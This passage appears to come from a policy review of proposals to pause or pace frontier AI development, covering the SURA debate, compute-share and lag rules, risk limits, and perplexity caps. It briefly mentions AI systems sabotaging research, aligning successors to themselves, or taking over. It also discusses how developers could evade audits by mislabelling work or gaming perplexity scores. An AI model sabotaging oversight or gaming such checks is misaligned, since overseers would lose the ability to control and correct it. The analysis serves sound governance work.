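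Gan's figures support that reasoning, since the world still faces a 29 percent risk if the leader alone stops for as long as it can. This support isn't independent, because Gan takes the starting risk and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The figures also weaken the objection that any pause by the leader would let its rival win. With a six-month lead, the leader could stop for several months to negotiate and still restart ahead, though it would have less of its lead left if the talks failed.

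The dispute among AI safety advocates was mostly about companies. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") in *Against SURA* (2026) for the view that safety-minded companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI even if others carry on.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Alexander's argument that a global pause (Plan A) would be best but probably won't happen. Alexander argues that people should therefore also prepare for Plan C, in which AI development continues and the outcome depends on how careful the leading companies are, and that Plan C is less likely to succeed if the most careful ones stop.

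*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would first extend their lead, then pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous. They would work on safety during the pause and release their system at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin, who wrote the essay and co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same plan as open nationalism about AI, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side conclude that they should accelerate. He judges such a plan by whether the world would be better if everyone followed the same rule, and if every developer followed this one, the result would be an all-out race.

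According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander replied that the first choice was still a mutual pause that included governments, and the second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Alexander also accepted that those companies might fail to agree to pause.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander, arguing that companies need a lead to take expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, evenly matched developers spend less on safety, which gives Decker's argument some support.

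In that model, a large lead improves safety, but a small one can reduce it by encouraging rivals to cut corners. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors also often reduces safety. Plan C therefore depends on the careful companies getting far ahead. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for a late pause. If that is right, Plan C would speed up the race and add only a few weeks of safety work.

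Gan's laboratory model doesn't settle the argument either, because it assumes that all the companies are equally careful. Under that assumption, one company's restraint lowers the risk. Alexander worries that the careful company would drop out, which could remove much of that benefit or reverse it.

Some of the disagreement is about what a unilateral pause would involve. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version. In Irving's version, a company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites others to join. If they don't, it resumes training. The company can define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition first. Mowshowitz is unsure, but also thinks reasonable forms of unilateral pause could help even if a global pause never happens.

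A conditional pause avoids the main objection to SURA because it doesn't require a company to stay out of the race permanently. How much of its lead the company loses depends on how soon it can tell whether others are pausing too. Irving points out that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, and the decision to resume would depend on such evidence. A country with a one-year lead could wait three months to find out and still have nine months left. A company with a one-month lead might lose it before its competitors had decided how to respond.

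## Choosing between a pause, a slower pace and a cap on risk

Slowing AI can mean stopping for a while, advancing at a lower speed, or advancing only as fast as a limit on risk allows. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers choosing a speed to pausing, but says nobody has settled what this would mean in practice. Unless someone does, policymakers may adopt a flawed version in a hurry.

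### Matching the slowdown to the curve

The shape of the requirement curve would narrow the choice, if people knew it.

| Requirement | Suitable slowdown | When to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Steep only at high capability | Slow down late | When the steep section is over |
| Safety tax peaks, then falls | Slow down through the peak | When research can keep up at full speed |
| Levels off | Pause | When researchers have found the solution |
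| Out of reach | Don't build the system | Only if research brings it within reach |

Suppose the requirement has a steep late section, so that each unit of capability (C) requires 10 more units of knowledge up to C = 15 and 40 more after that. Developers start at C = 10 with the required 100 units and add 20 a year. Advancing by 1 unit of capability a year, they reach C = 15 with 50 units to spare. The surplus lasts until C = 17.5, when they have to halve their pace. They reach C = 20 in year 12.5 instead of year 10.

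A delay of two and a half years at the start would produce the same stock of knowledge at C = 20. If the slowdown comes late instead, people get the benefits of the earlier systems sooner and researchers have stronger models to study, but they spend the extra time with more dangerous models.

If the requirement at C = 20 were 1,000 units, research at 20 units a year would take 45 years to meet it. A five-year pause would leave developers far short. Unless research became much faster, they would have to wait decades or not build the system.

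Current evidence is too weak to show which of these cases applies, so a government needs a rule that works reasonably well in several of them, or one that it can adjust as it learns more.

### Four ways to slow down one country's companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
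- Minimum compute shares, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capability research.
- A lag on the models used for AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or align its successor to itself.
- A monthly risk limit. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's existential risk, which could not exceed, for example, 1 percent a month.

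The project suggests starting with the pause, which needs almost no preparation, and working toward the risk limit, which it describes as the best option if governments can carry it out well. The project also suggests using either the compute shares or the lag, but not both.

A limit of 1 percent a month still allows a high total risk. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe about 42 percent, rising to about 59 percent over 30 months. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and points out that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It suggests 1 percent because it thinks the US could reduce the total risk only to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly.

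### Where the extra time goes

The AI Futures Project criticizes its own proposal for fixed compute shares because most of the extra time it provides comes while AI systems are still fairly weak. The project cares most about slowing down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety research.

Gan's equations show the same pattern. The next table applies three of the options to the 18-month scenario from its start. In the table, capability research gets 10 percent of computing power instead of 5, because the AI Futures Project assumes safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. The table leaves out the risk limit because the delay it causes depends on how fast researchers learn.

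| Rule | Delay at half the capability range | Delay to the final model | Time spent on the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause, unrestricted restart | 6.1 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Fixed compute shares | 9.4 months | 10.2 months | 3.7 months |
| Nine-month lag on research models | 4.5 months | 7.5 months | 6.0 months |

With fixed shares, more than nine of the ten months gained come before the halfway point. By then, the developer's total computing power is almost three times what it would have been at full speed, which makes up for much of its smaller research share. The lag gains less time overall but doubles the time spent on the second half. It has the most effect when capability is rising fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one.

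Spending more time late in the climb can increase the risk. Gan compares versions of these rules that each use a year of delay. If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8, because the developer spends longer with its most dangerous models. Gan also tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Fixed shares lower the risk in every case, by 15 to 71 points, while the lag's effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

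In Gan's model, late delay works best when safety research becomes more productive as models improve or computing power grows, or when the danger continues after the final model arrives. The AI Futures Project prefers late delay, which is reasonable if stronger models make safety research much faster. If they don't, shifting computing power to safety early is better.

### Testing whether a limit and a deadline are compatible

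A government may want to promise both that risk will stay below a limit and that its companies won't fall behind a rival. Gan tests whether a government can keep both promises if the hazard must stay below 0.0492 a month and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

1. Bringing the final model under the limit takes about 5.8 halvings of its hazard. At 2.9 months each, with all computing power assigned to safety, that is at least 17.2 months of learning (the unrounded figures give slightly more than 5.8 × 2.9).
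2. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12. That makes 30 months.
3. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so safety research has to be at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

If research were half as productive as assumed, the developer would need about 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises under any rule. It would have to accept a longer delay or a looser limit. The tightest limit achievable in 30 months would be about 0.08 a month.

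The lowest workable productivity depends heavily on how much delay is possible.

| Delay allowed | Total time | Productivity needed, compared with Gan's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 30 months | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 42 months | 0.41 |
| 60 months | 78 months | 0.22 |

Passing this test doesn't guarantee success, because the test assumes that safety research gets every chip for the whole period, leaving none for advancing capability. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work, and proposes learning first and developing afterward.

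For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power to study the first model's safety. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its stock of chips has grown by then, so development takes only one eighth of them, and the rest go to safety research.

This policy works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the policy also has to cover step hazard. On the final step at the original pace, step hazard equals state hazard, so the developer needs one more halving. The policy requires 4.74 units of knowledge in total. At a productivity of 0.69, research produces 1.96 units in the first year and 2.78 in the following 18 months, which is just enough.

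At that productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. They get no services until month 30, and probably no company could survive that delay without government support.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research could greatly reduce the loss of services under this policy. If a government could rule out any productivity below Gan's figure, the developer could learn for 7.5 months and then devote 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The loss of services over five years would fall to 4.1 percent, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

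Gan's results neither rule out a workable policy nor provide one for values between 0.57 and 0.69. Learning first also depends on early knowledge keeping its value. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, the policy needs more productive research than Gan assumes.

A government that doesn't know how productive safety research is has to choose between an uncertain delay and an uncertain level of danger. Under a limit on hazard, less productive research leads to a longer delay. In Gan's version of the limit, the delay is 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under fixed compute shares, models arrive on the same dates however productive the research is, but they are more dangerous if it goes badly.

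### How each form fails

Each form of slowdown can look successful on paper while failing to reduce the risk.

| Form | How it fails | How that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Developers start it after the hazard has passed the limit | The hazard stays too high even though development has stopped |
| Pause | Nobody has set a condition for restarting | Development resumes without new evidence of safety, or the end date keeps moving |
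| Minimum compute shares | Companies label capability work as safety | Capability keeps rising quickly although its reported share is small |
| Lag on research models | Companies accumulate stronger models for later use | Progress jumps when the lag ends |
| Risk limit | Nobody can measure the risk | Assessors' estimates differ too much to show whether a company complies |

In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed passes the limit at month 13.1. Stopping development immediately would roughly halve the hazard by eliminating step hazard. Shortly before month 15, the current model's state hazard reaches the limit on its own. From then on, stopping development wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to withdraw the model or exceed the limit until researchers had learned more.

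A restart condition has to cover the next model as well as the current one. Suppose a paused developer's hazard is 0.04 a month, below the limit of 0.0492. In Gan's scenario, resuming at the original pace would double it to 0.08. To stay under the limit, the developer could restart at less than a quarter of that pace, or wait until its hazard had fallen to about 0.025. Waiting would take almost six months at the usual rate of learning, or under three if the developer moved its computing power for capability research to safety. Later models would need further checks, because their hazard is higher. A developer that has never paused needs the same checks before each step.

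Research is hard to label as safety work because much of it also improves capability. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety share, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be helping its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The project suggests starting with a 5 percent share and raising it if the research advances safety without advancing capability too much.

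A later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), counts the capability work instead. Companies would log every computing job and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Any job that helps capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also think it is better to count too much work as capability research than too little. Counting broadly makes evasion harder but discourages some useful safety work.

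On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company reporting 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent. In Gan's model, its research would then go about 18 percent faster than its report implied.

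Risk is harder to audit than computing power. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. The average is about 2 percent, which exceeds a 1 percent limit. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average is about 0.6 percent, and the company complies. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to influence the choice of assessors. The AI Futures Project also worries that a government could use such judgments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule on computing power that applied equally to everyone.

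### Plan A and OpenAI's evolving limits

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US can gain at most about a year by slowing its own companies while China carries on. Larsen and Dean think that limiting capability research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a lasting agreement.

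Their preferred agreements include Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for international coordination. Its five-year pause would allow far more time for research. Under Gan's test, a five-year delay would keep a developer under the same risk limit only if safety research were at least 0.22 times as productive as assumed, whereas a one-year delay would require at least 0.57 times. Governments would also have time to train assessors and correct their mistakes, which would make a risk limit more practical.

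A long agreement needs stronger enforcement than a short domestic pause. Plan A would make all AI research public and modify data centers so that they could run models but not train them. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", because otherwise, if the agreement collapsed, each country could have a huge stock of chips and a reason to race.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for "evolving" limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, so progress would depend on safeguards instead of a schedule. This suits a requirement that keeps rising, because every new level of capability needs fresh evidence.

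In a short commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be true if developers could raise a limit whenever they reached it. To restrain developers, the proposal would need to specify safeguards in advance and have someone other than the developer judge them.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain perplexity scores until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. Developers measure perplexity and the closely related pretraining loss after pretraining, so neither reflects what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results.

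Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two problems from Kaplan's post. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

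OpenAI's models show how much reinforcement learning can add. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the measure differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit could restrain more of today's progress than it would have in those years.

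Developers could also manipulate their perplexity scores. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and so appear useless. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a company could also change its training data or how it splits text into pieces, and experts might disagree about whether that counted as cheating.

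Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. Like Kaplan, they point out that companies could keep finding better training methods while the limit is in place, so capabilities could jump if it were relaxed. They still support the proposal as a first standard, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would like it to restrict research on pretraining methods too.

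Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their choice of measures suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from building better AI systems without human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposals for AI legislation include a speed limit for a similar purpose.

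A perplexity limit would work better alongside audited limits on computing power. Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss, but it still uses chips, which auditors could count. Measuring perplexity would help reveal the use of better pretraining methods, which can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips.
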